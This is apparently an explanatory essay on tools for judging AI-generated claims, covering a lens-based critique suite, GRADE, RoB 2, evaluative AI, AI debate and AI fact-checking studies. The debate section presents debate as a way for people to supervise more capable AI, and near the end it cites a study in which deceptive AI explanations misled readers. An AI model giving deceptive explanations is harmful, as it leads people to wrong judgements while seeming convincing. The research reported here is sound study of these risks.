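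The stopping rule is to suspend the analysis after two consecutive triage cycles produce no material shift in interpretation. This prevents endless checking, though the user has to decide what counts as material. One of Kelly's sample prompts uses a stricter version, which stops the run when two lenses in a row return "none" or "weak". If someone applied that version to all twenty lenses in random order, and three of them would have produced a stronger finding, the run would end after the first two lenses and miss all three about 72% of the time (17/20 × 16/19). Using a short, fixed list of questions and always running all of it avoids this problem.

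The governance lenses limit the Suite itself. Under the consent lens, for example, the model needs permission to criticise a user's beliefs unless there is imminent harm, such as a threat of violence. The model may refuse a task only if the consent and tolerance lenses both support the refusal, or if the user suspends the analysis and records why.

One of the foundational lenses can also pause or veto the others. If three lenses report the same missing source, the model should treat it as one problem, so that readers do not count it three times.

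### Whether the Suite avoids verdicts

Kelly promises findings that do not declare an answer right or wrong. Some of his own examples break that promise.

In one example, an assistant answering a medical question says that a patient "will" experience some outcome. The confidence lens flags the word and recommends "may", a qualification or the relevant base rates, even though under Appendix B, the model is not supposed to recommend actions. The advice also depends on a view of the medical evidence, because whether "will" is too strong depends on how likely the outcome is. If the outcome is almost certain, changing "will" to "may" makes the sentence less accurate.

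The error taxonomy includes the tag "Fabricated Reference", which settles a question of fact, whether the cited work exists. The sample finding in the appendix uses the more cautious word "unverifiable" for the source but keeps the tag. In the memo example, when the colleague could not find the 2024 trial, a model might have applied the tag, and it would have been wrong. The statement "A search of two research databases on 4 March found no such trial" would still have been true after the report turned up.

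The lenses also look mainly for faults. Many lens instructions list things the model should not flag, such as confident claims with proper sources, which should reduce false alarms. But the best result a sound claim can get is "no findings". If each of twenty lenses wrongly flagged 5% of sound claims, and the mistakes were independent, about 64% of sound claims would receive at least one flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). One-sided flags are also a display problem, but changing the layout can't add favourable findings that the tool never looked for.

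### Kelly's position on ground truth

Several lenses depend on disputed theories of knowledge. The "Ground Truth Dissolver" draws on Donna Haraway's view that every observation comes from a partial position. The lens for scientism, meaning scientific authority stretched beyond its proper scope, draws on Paul Feyerabend, who argued that no single scientific method has a monopoly on truth. The wider theory comes from *Situated Epistemic Infrastructures* (Kelly, 2025), which argues that stable communities with shared standards no longer explain how knowledge gains authority, and that knowledge now passes through a shifting mixture of search engines, chatbots, databases and institutions.

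Kelly thinks that readers who depend entirely on a model have no outside standard for calling its output an error. He therefore asks whether an invented source is a factual error, a by-product of the training data, or a failure to make the model admit ignorance. He writes that people can still establish knowledge with effort, and that "dissolving" a claim to ground truth means exposing its assumptions.

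The three descriptions in the question about the invented source can all be true at once, because "factual error" describes the output and the other two concern its cause.

Kelly's position works better for claims whose terms involve a choice about what to measure. In one of his examples, "crime" means reported incidents, and people report fewer crimes when they distrust the police. The memo's "scores" similarly depend on which reading test the researchers used. The official would benefit from asking about the test, and can do so without accepting Haraway's philosophy.

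The theory causes more trouble when a flag depends on it. Phrases such as "experts universally agree" trigger the ground truth lens, which exempts only well-sourced claims that acknowledge their limits. The lens could therefore flag an unsourced sentence saying that experts universally agree that smoking causes lung cancer, even though it does. If an official took the flag as a reason to doubt the link, the designer's theory would have steered them.

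The confidence lens has a different weakness, which is that Kelly supports it with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those theorems concern what certain formal systems of mathematics can prove, so they cannot show whether a sentence about a reading trial is overconfident.

### Kelly's safeguards

Kelly anticipates many of these objections. He tells users never to treat findings as verdicts and to log who ran the Suite and why. He also tells them to mark borderline cases as borderline, such as a cluster of citations to one institution, which may reflect expertise or gatekeeping. He warns that heavy use could turn the Suite into a "paranoid auditor", and that a company could reduce the error taxonomy to a "hallucination check" button that makes its product look accountable.

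These precautions would reduce misuse, but they are not enough to keep verdicts out. Most of them depend on the model following an instruction or the reader remembering one. People affected by a finding can attach an objection, but neither the Suite nor its users settle the dispute. If a researcher proved that the trial was real, the "Fabricated Reference" tag would stay in the record beside the proof. Keeping both is reasonable when people disagree about values, but a tool should withdraw a factual finding once someone shows it is false.

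Rewording the findings would do more than adding another warning.

| Wording in the Suite | Wording that reports a checkable fact |
|---|---|
| Replace "will" with "may" | "The answer says 'will' and gives no figure for how often this happens." |
| "Fabricated Reference" | "A search of these databases on this date found no work with this title." |
| "No findings" | "The cited page gives the same figure for the same group of pupils." |

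### No controlled test

Kelly wants users to judge the Suite by whether it reveals hidden conditions, preserves disagreement, stays in proportion and keeps enough trust for an inquiry to continue. He also says the Suite is legitimate only if it is shown to reduce harmful dependence on AI. He writes that using it manually has shifted practitioners' attention, but he doesn't report the number of participants, any results or a comparison group.

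The appendices contain no controlled test either. Appendix B sets four exercises for the model. In one, the user asks for two or three lenses, and the model passes if its findings quote the text and fails if it gives verdicts. In another, the user asks the model to rank cultures by value, and it should refuse. Kelly reports no results for these exercises, which would measure how well a model follows the method, not whether a person judges claims better.

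Some of his criteria are too easy to meet. He counts slowing premature judgement as a success, but a tool that made the official hesitate equally over every claim would do that. He also counts a justified refusal to run the Suite. Reduced dependence is a more demanding criterion, because researchers could test it by comparing people who use the Suite with people who do not.

### GRADE and RoB 2 in medicine

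Medical reviewers must decide how much to rely on studies they did not carry out. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to assess all the evidence about one outcome, such as a drug's effect on deaths. They rate their certainty in that evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

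- weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with one another
- evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- estimates with wide ranges
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished

They can also raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large.

Under GRADE, the 12% figure would lose marks for its wide range of 1% to 23%. It would also lose marks if a council wanted to know what will happen to every enrolled pupil, because it describes only those who attended every session. A GRADE rating goes further than an assessment tool should, since "high certainty" means the reviewers are confident the true effect lies close to the estimate. The rating still leaves the decision open, and panels rate the strength of a recommendation separately because that also depends on harms, costs and what patients value.

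RoB 2, the second version of the Cochrane risk-of-bias tool, has a narrower scope. Reviewers use it to rate one result from one randomised trial in five areas: how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether people departed from the planned treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. Reviewers answer specific questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Published rules turn the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers can overrule if they give a reason.

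A result is low risk overall only if it is low risk in all five areas, and high risk in any one area makes it high risk overall. If the reading trial was randomised, the 12% figure would probably raise concerns under the second area. Pupils who attend every session may be keener or have more support at home, so they could have done better without the programme. The rating would not show that 12% is wrong or how far off it is.

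Two features of RoB 2 would improve the Suite. In RoB 2, "no information" is a separate answer from "no", and reviewers have to justify a favourable finding of "low risk".

### The Admiralty code and lateral reading

Intelligence officers often cannot repeat an observation or question the person who made it. With the Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, they rate the source and the information separately. The source gets a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they cannot judge its reliability. The information gets a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they cannot judge it. An improbable report from a usually reliable source is therefore rated B5.

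For the memo, the official might rate the colleague B, but the colleague only passed on a sentence that came from the assistant. The official has no record of the assistant's accuracy on local programmes, so should rate the claim F6. Finding the trial report would change the number for the claim about pupils who attended every session, but it would not justify giving the assistant a good letter, because one correct figure is too little evidence that the assistant is reliable.

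The number rating can amount to a verdict, since 2 means "probably true". An assessment tool could rate the source and the information separately, and include the categories for "cannot judge", without using that scale. The code does not specify what the officer should conclude from all the reports together, and its two characters do not record the reasons for either rating.

Lateral reading is the habit of opening new tabs to find out what others say about the organisation behind an unfamiliar website, instead of studying the page for signs of quality. If the trial report came from the programme's publisher, a search elsewhere might show who paid for the study. This would give the official a reason to look for an independent trial, but it would not show that the 12% figure was wrong.

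Lateral reading helps with AI text because the reader checks other sources instead of studying the fluent prose, whereas with most of the Suite's lenses the reader goes back to the wording. An answer without links has no publisher to investigate except the AI company, so the reader must search for the claim itself.

| Instrument | What people rate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Certainty in all the evidence about an outcome | What to do, which also depends on costs and values |
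| RoB 2 | Risk of bias in one trial result | Whether the result is wrong, and by how much |
| Admiralty code | The source and the information, separately | What all the reports add up to |
| Lateral reading | The reputation of a source | Whether this particular claim is true |

All four require a person to find something outside the sentence, such as a study, a track record or another organisation's opinion. How closely different raters agree needs separate testing.

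### Three conditions for warranted reliance

Karnatak and colleagues rate the relationship between a particular user and a particular answer. They set three conditions for reliance to be warranted:

- **Epistemic humility.** The system shows where its competence ends and tells the user what to do about it, for instance by pointing to a database where the user can check a citation.
- **Epistemic access.** The user can match each claim to its evidence, see why the system chose its sources, and contest the answer.
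- **Resistance to epistemic injustice.** The system does not give people less credit because of who they are, and it takes the needs of people without professional status seriously.

A system must meet all three, because success on one cannot make up for failure on another. If an assistant needs at least 6 out of 10 on each and scores 9, 9 and 3, its average of 7 would hide the failure. RoB 2 treats its five areas in much the same way.

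The third condition covers a failure that checking sources would miss. Karnatak and colleagues describe IatroBench, a medical benchmark in which researchers put 22 clinical cases to five models, once as a patient's question and once as a physician's. The models gave more complete guidance when the question was framed as a physician's. A physician rated some answers harmful because they withheld help, but an automated judge found no such harm in 73% of them. A model using the Suite to examine another model's answers might likewise miss what they leave out.

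In the memo's case, the assistant fell short on humility because it stated the 12% without saying it had no source, and on access because it gave the colleague no source to open. The colleague can't tell from one chat whether the assistant met the third condition. They would have to ask the same question once as a parent and once as a professor, then compare the answers.

Karnatak and colleagues offer principles, not a validated scoring system. Designers have to set the thresholds for each use, and the conditions do not establish whether an answer is true. They also warn of "misinformed deference", where a user pays careful attention to a misleading signal of reliability. A Suite finding marked "strong" could have this effect. When the risk is higher, Karnatak and colleagues would slow the user down with prompts based on evidence such as disagreement between sources. Kelly's triage also requires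 more effort when the stakes are higher, but it leaves the choice of evidence to the user and the model.

### Freezing the list of claims

A tool can run every check correctly and still check the wrong claim. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) addresses this problem in research, where AI systems now produce results faster than people can referee them. An AI system usually has to translate a claim into code before other software can test it. If the translation changes the claim, a successful test applies only to the changed version.

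Their remedy is to freeze the list of claims before any check runs, so the AI cannot quietly replace a hard claim with an easier one. Each program then works from the frozen wording, never from another program's code. The AI also translates each piece of code back into a plain sentence, so a person can compare it with the original. Published rules settle minor ambiguities in advance. When one reading could be true and another false, the system checks both.

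Eigner and colleagues demonstrated this with a claim that the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The derivative is (1 − x)e⁻ˣ, which is zero at x = 1, so the maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Two of the three programs refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, while the third was inconclusive on both. Only the person who made the claim could say which reading they meant.

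The memo's sentence is ambiguous in the same way. "Raised scores by 12%" could refer to pupils who attended every session or to all enrolled pupils, for whom the report gives 4%. A tool should list both readings before it opens the report. Otherwise it may find "12%", report a match, and leave the official to assume that the figure covers all enrolled pupils.

In this framework, a person makes the decisions at four points: stating the claims at the start, reviewing the readings after the checks, ruling on each mismatch, and accepting or rejecting the results. The programs still label claims as proved or refuted, so an assessment tool should borrow the frozen list but leave out the labels.

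The demonstration covered only two claims and did not include the later audit, so it cannot show how often the method catches mistakes. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that the same AI wrote the code for every program and the translations back into words, and could have misread a claim the same way each time. One of their audit steps is an easy way to catch some failures, and involves changing a detail that matters and running the check again. If someone changes 12% to 21% in the memo and the tool still reports that the source matches, the tool is not comparing the numbers.

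### A short list for the memo

A designer could combine the better features of these instruments in five questions, each with room for a favourable answer and for missing information.

| Question | Possible answers | Answer for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading of the claim is the tool checking? | A person chooses before the checks | Two readings: pupils who attended every session, or all enrolled pupils |
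| Did the assistant name a source? | Yes, no, no information | No. Someone found the trial report later. |
| Does the source support each reading? | Fully, partly, no, not checked | Fully for pupils who attended every session. For all enrolled pupils, it gives 4%. |
| Is the claim as cautious as the source? | More, equally, less, not checked | Less. The memo leaves out the range of 1% to 23%. |
| What do others say about the source's publisher? | A short summary, nothing found, not checked | Not checked |

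The tool cannot answer the first question for the official. If the decision is whether to pay for every pupil who enrols, the official needs the second reading, and the relevant figure is 4%.

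## Building the tool to show evidence for and against

The official now knows that the trial found a difference of only 4% among all enrolled pupils, but still has to decide whether to buy the programme. Miller's evaluative AI starts from that decision. Like an assessment tool, it shows the history of a sentence and leaves the conclusion to the person, but it also presents evidence about the world, such as trial results.

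### How evaluative AI works

Miller models the procedure on the way people explain something puzzling. They guess at causes, look for evidence on each guess, settle on one for the time being, and reopen the question if new evidence arrives. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. With a tool, it goes like this:

1. The person names a hypothesis. The tool may suggest others or filter out unlikely ones.
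2. The tool returns evidence for the hypothesis and evidence against it.
3. The person names an alternative and gets both kinds of evidence for that too.
4. The person compares the alternatives, asks for more evidence if necessary, and decides.
5. The person records the decision, the evidence and the rejected options, so that someone can reopen the question later.

For the reading programme, the official might end up with this:

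| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| It raises scores for all pupils who enrol | Enrolled pupils scored 4% higher than the comparison group. | That difference may be due to chance. |
| It helps only pupils who attend every session | Those pupils scored 12% higher. | They may be keener, and could have done better without it. |
| It helps nobody | The 4% difference may be due to chance. | The range for pupils who attended every session, 1% to 23%, excludes zero. |

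One fact can appear in two rows, because what counts against one hypothesis may support another.

Miller gives the example of a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses, three of which the tool highlights. It lists the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back as evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. It lists the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask for the same two lists for melanoma.

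Explanations do little to reduce the fixation that Miller attributes to recommendations, because they usually give reasons for the recommended option. Even an answer to "Why A and not B?" compares B only with A, the recommended option, so a doctor who doubts A gets no help in choosing between B and C.

Miller cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. A tool therefore needn't discourage first guesses, as long as it makes the evidence against them easy to find.

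Miller has in mind users like an official who chooses one reading programme a year, has time to explore and is accountable for the choice. He accepts that recommendations may work better for high-volume decisions, such as those of a clerk sorting 500 forms a day. He also concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too.

### Weight of evidence

A program needs some way to decide whether a fact counts for or against a hypothesis, and how much. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x,

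weight of evidence = ln [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero does neither. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the program can draw each weight as a bar and add up the bars.

Suppose the official has two independent pieces of evidence about the programme, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 0.5. Their weights are about 1.10 and −0.69, which add up to 0.41, the natural logarithm of 1.5. By Bayes' rule, if the official started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, they move to odds of 1.5 to 1, which is 60%.

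Now suppose that the first item is the publisher's press release, and that the tool also finds a news article copied from it. If the program treats the article as a new item with a ratio of 3, it calculates 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, and the official moves to 82%. The correct weight for a second item takes the first into account:

ln [P(x₂ | x₁ and h) / P(x₂ | x₁ and not h)]

If the newspaper would have copied the release whether or not the programme worked, this ratio is 1, the article's weight is zero, and the official stays at 60%. Le and colleagues built their tool with a model that assumes independence and applied it to house prices, where features such as a house's age and construction quality may well be related.

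The weight also depends on which hypotheses are on the list, because "not h" covers all the others. Suppose a finding has a probability of 40% if A is true, 20% if B is true and 80% if C is true. If the list contains only A and B, the ratio for A is 2, so the finding supports A. If the designer adds C, and B and C are equally likely beforehand, the finding's average probability under the alternatives is 50%, so the ratio for A falls to 0.8 and the finding counts against A.

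### Evidence compared with recommendations

Le and colleagues tested the approach on 302 lay people, who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three kinds of help: the model's prediction with the evidence for it, that evidence with the prediction hidden, or the evidence for and against each of the three price levels. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them.

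| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated likelihoods were from the right answers, so lower is better. People who saw evidence on all three prices did slightly better than either of the other groups, and the groups' times did not differ significantly. They followed far fewer wrong predictions than the group that saw predictions, but rejected somewhat more right ones.

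Which design is better depends on how often the model is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a model that was right about 90% of houses, people would make one of these two mistakes on about 27% of houses with the evidence and 23% with the prediction. The two designs would lead to equally many mistakes if the model were right about 76% of the time. This is only a rough guide because people might treat a better model differently, but it suggests that evidence helps most when the model is often wrong.

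Another 95 people explained their choices in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, those who saw evidence on all three prices used it more often than the other groups did. People who saw evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored it, seemingly because they could not tell which price it supported.

A later experiment found no gain in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some had no help. The others had help from GPT-4, calibrated to be right 70% of the time. This help took the form of a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives, or evidence without a recommendation.

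The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in discrimination, the ability to tell real themes from false ones, but they did differ in response bias. This was measured as c, where a lower value means people need less evidence before they answer "yes". Compared with the group that had no help, c was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation added and 0.21 lower with tools for exploring alternatives. With evidence alone it was only 0.09 lower, a difference that chance could explain. Adding other evidence to a recommendation therefore did not cancel its effect.

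This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was not clearly harmful. People without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (their c was about 1.16, where 0 is neutral), so recommendations moved them towards neutral. With a lower threshold, people accept more false themes but miss fewer real ones, and which error is worse depends on the task. The difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is also small relative to standard errors of 0.06. The result moderately supports the idea that evidence alone does not change people's own standards.

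It also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. Le and colleagues may have found no such difference because their recommendation group also had evidence to read.

People may not like the extra work. Miller expects users to prefer less effort, as they did in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where methods that made people think for themselves slightly reduced over-reliance but were the least popular. Of more than 100 people at a talk, only three preferred Bluster, an imaginary friend of Miller's who gives answers, to his other imaginary friend, Prudence. But they were choosing between characters in a story, not using a tool with a deadline approaching.

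### Two medical tools

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a skin-cancer tool built on the same weights. The user uploads a magnified photograph of a lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool shows which features of the image count for or against that diagnosis. In one version, the features have medical names, such as "regular pigmentation". In the other, the software finds the features itself and labels them only with numbers, so the user has to work out what each feature means from five other images that share it.

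Le and colleagues tested the software on 140 images. With one of three underlying networks, the version with numbered features scored 80.6 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 80.3 for the original image classifier. Explaining the image through eight features therefore had little effect on accuracy. No doctors took part in the test, so it does not show whether the tool improves diagnosis.

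*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) reports on an 18-month study of a tool that doctors used at a Norwegian hospital. The tool estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. It displays a risk score, so the study does not test showing evidence without a recommendation. Three clinicians saw the results for nine infants, each time after deciding on treatment.

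The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, but learned little. They then showed the clinicians only the score. The second infant's score was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what the score was based on. The developers eventually added a graph with a separate score for every five seconds of video, so the clinicians could replay the highest-scoring moments and judge the movements for themselves.

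The eighth infant scored 76%, although the clinicians had judged the risk low. One of them said, "My first thought is: what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did another movement assessment, on which the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to follow the child more closely. The study doesn't establish whether the score or their first judgement was right, so the graph may have prompted a useful second look or made them doubt a sound judgement.

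Sporsem and colleagues warn that replaying video takes time, which may disappoint managers who expect AI to speed up work. They also describe an illusion of understanding. The graph shows when the score rose but not why. When it rose at the end of another infant's video, the clinicians noticed a clenched fist at that point, and it was natural to assume that the model had reacted to the fist. Two of the researchers were also informants in the study, and one could profit if the tool is sold.

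### Arguments about evidence

A list of weights can't show that one piece of evidence undermines another. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes to fix this with computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network. Each fact and hypothesis has an initial weight between 0 and 1, and weighted links between them mark support or attack. A formula then calculates each item's final strength from its initial weight and the strengths of the items that support or attack it.

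In the press release example, the news article supports the claim that the programme works. A new item, "The newspaper copied the press release", attacks the article. This weakens the article before its strength is counted towards the claim, and the official can see why. The network represents an undercutting defeater in this way. It can also link hypotheses to one another, so that symptoms support a diagnosis, which in turn supports a treatment.

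Users can dispute any part of the network. An official who thinks the tool gives the press release too much weight can lower that weight and see what changes. Le and colleagues had already suggested letting people discount evidence they consider irrelevant, but with the network, users can also challenge a link or add a missing fact.

Yin and colleagues want the tool to finish by ranking the hypotheses, which would come close to giving a verdict. In their medical illustration, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a strength of 0.40, ahead of an asthma treatment at 0.31. The researchers call such a ranking the system's preference, not a final decision. But Miller himself warned in 2023 that showing probabilities for each option might make people fixate on the most likely one, and a ranking could easily do the same. An assessment tool could use the network without the ranking.

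The ranking rules also don't prevent double-counting. Under one rule, extra supporting evidence never lowers a hypothesis's rank, so ten copies of the press release can't hurt the claim and may help it, unless someone adds the item that attacks the copies. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes a correctly built network, that extracting one from text remains difficult, and that users could add misleading evidence. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the idea on users.

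### AI debate

In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, hoping that a false argument would be harder to defend than to expose. The models choose the arguments, whereas in evaluative AI the person chooses which hypotheses to examine.

Early results on debate were mixed, according to a summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they could not read in full. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger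 models also helped weaker judges in that situation. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides over three rounds. In another 448, one copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. The judges could question the models, which had sources to cite.

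| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Single adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Single adviser, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

For sceptical judges, the final difference between debate and the single adviser was not statistically significant. The single adviser also swayed many judges in both directions, which can't be seen in the averages. When judges started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, 75% of them changed their minds. When they started out right and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept their answer, which shows how easily a one-sided case can overturn a correct belief. The comparison exaggerates the everyday harm of a single adviser, though,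 because a good assistant would be wrong less than half the time.

Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, mostly obscure technologies, and newer debaters (Claude Opus 4.5). Their five experiments involved 507 people, each in only one session. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would give 50%, so just over half of the debate group's gain only brought it up to chance. Even so, the result agrees with the COVID-19 experiment.

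Combining people's answers after the debate helped further. With each person's vote weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Language models were less reliable judges. In tests without an assigned prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A designer therefore can't test a debate on another model to find out whether it will help officials.

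Debate would also be poorly suited to the reading programme. In both experiments, the researchers knew that one of the two answers was true. If one model argued that the programme works and the other that it doesn't, both might fail to mention that the answer could depend on attendance. The official would need to add that possibility.

### Who chooses the evidence

All these designs leave the conclusion to the person, but somebody still decides which evidence the person sees. Suppose there are ten independent studies of the reading programme. Three support it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and seven count against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. An official who starts at 50% could end up in very different places:

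| Studies shown | Combined ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1/16 | 6% |
| Three for and three against | 1 | 50% |
| The three in favour | 8 | 89% |

Every statement in each version could be accurate, but the last row still involves steering. Three favourable studies would account for a belief of 89% if they were the only studies, and the official assumed they were. The steering is the extra distance the official's belief moved compared with that of someone who knew the tool had left out every unfavourable study.

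The middle row shows false balance, giving two sides equal space when the evidence is unequal. It still hides four unfavourable studies and makes a weak claim look evenly contested, though it looks fairer than the last row. Debate has this problem by its structure, because each side gets the same number of turns. When Carro and colleagues had models debate whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed, the model defending the false side had as many words as its opponent.

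Equal space can still help people who start out wrong, as both debate experiments suggest, but it may harm people who start out right. In the COVID-19 sessions, between 12% and 20% of initially correct answers became wrong after a debate, depending on how confident the judge had been, compared with 27% to 41% after advice from a single adviser. A tool that reported the balance of evidence might have turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones than either, but Rahman and colleagues did not test one.

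Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a plausible argument for almost anything. If a tool always finds three points for each side, finding three points against a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that the claim is false. The official has to look at the points themselves. If the colleague had also asked the assistant for evidence against the programme, having both lists would not have shown which side had more support.

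A tool can reduce these problems by reporting its search along with its results, for example: "The search found ten studies. Three report a benefit and seven do not. The tool shows all ten." In case there are too many studies to show, designers should decide before the search how the tool will select them, and display that rule next to the evidence. The selection should have the same proportions of findings as the full set. Designers should let a column stay empty, with a note such as "The search of these two databases found no evidence against this", instead of filling it with weak points for symmetry. The official should also be able to add a hypothesis and open the studies the tool left out.

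One large trial can outweigh seven small ones, so counting studies isn't enough. Somebody has to judge how strong each study is, and a designer who turns that judgement into a weight should show where it came from. Even honestly selected evidence can mislead. For one house in the price experiment, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Le and colleagues report that every participant chose the medium price, but the right answer was high.

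## Choosing the wording, order and timing of what readers see

A tool can steer the official even if it shows all ten studies of the reading programme. Its designer has to put one study first, choose words and colours for the findings, and decide when they appear. Any of these choices can change the official's conclusion without adding evidence. Most experiments on these choices concern fact-checks, chatbots and content labels rather than assessment tools, but the displays are similar enough for designers to learn from.

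### AI fact-checks of headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 helped people judge political news. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines, half of them true, and asked some participants whether they believed each headline and others whether they would share it. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's assessment under each one, a third could click a button to reveal the assessment, and a fourth saw human fact-checks.

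The researchers measured discernment, which here means the percentage of true headlines that people believed (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones. The table compares each kind of help with no help.

| Help | Change in discernment, belief | Change in discernment, sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's assessment, always shown | −4.5 points | −0.4 points |
| ChatGPT's assessment, on request | −0.3 points | −0.7 points |
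| Human fact-checks | +18.1 points | +9.0 points |

Only the human fact-checks made a statistically significant difference. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true, called four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the data and puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as a wrong answer.

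Participants who always saw the assessments were about 13 percentage points less likely to believe the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false, and 9 points more likely to believe the two false headlines for which it gave an unsure answer. In its unsure answers, ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information, and readers may have taken this as mild support. Two headlines are too few to show that unsure wording usually has this effect.

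The success of the human fact-checks doesn't show that people trust humans more, because nobody told the participants who had written them. The fact-checks opened with a clear statement such as "The above claim is True" and commented on the publisher's reputation. The group that saw them also answered about a year after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to human or AI help.

Newer systems make fewer mistakes. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot, and rated it again. The chatbots used GPT-5.1 with web search, one drawing on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. The chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. The table gives the average change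 in trust in each of the two experiments.

| | After a correct verdict | After a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 |
| False headlines | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

As in the earlier results, people followed a fact-checker that was wrong. But these chatbots did more good than harm, because they were usually right. In the first experiment, a chatbot that was right about only half of the true headlines would have left average trust in those headlines almost unchanged. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference. However, He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change may come from answering the same question again.

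A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both experiments, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers raised it. The "unverifiable" verdict also lowered trust in true headlines in one experiment but raised it slightly in the other. Readers evidently don't agree on what an uncertain verdict means, so a tool that finds nothing should list what it searched instead of printing "unverifiable".

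Giving reasons with a verdict does not protect readers from being misled. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that people who read deceptive AI explanations were 14 percentage points less accurate at rating headlines than people who got no feedback.

### Warnings, colours and scores

A warning on one claim can also change how people read claims that have no warning. He and colleagues cite research on the implied truth effect, in which people take unlabelled false content to be true, and on the tainted truth effect, in which mistaken warnings lower trust in accurate content.

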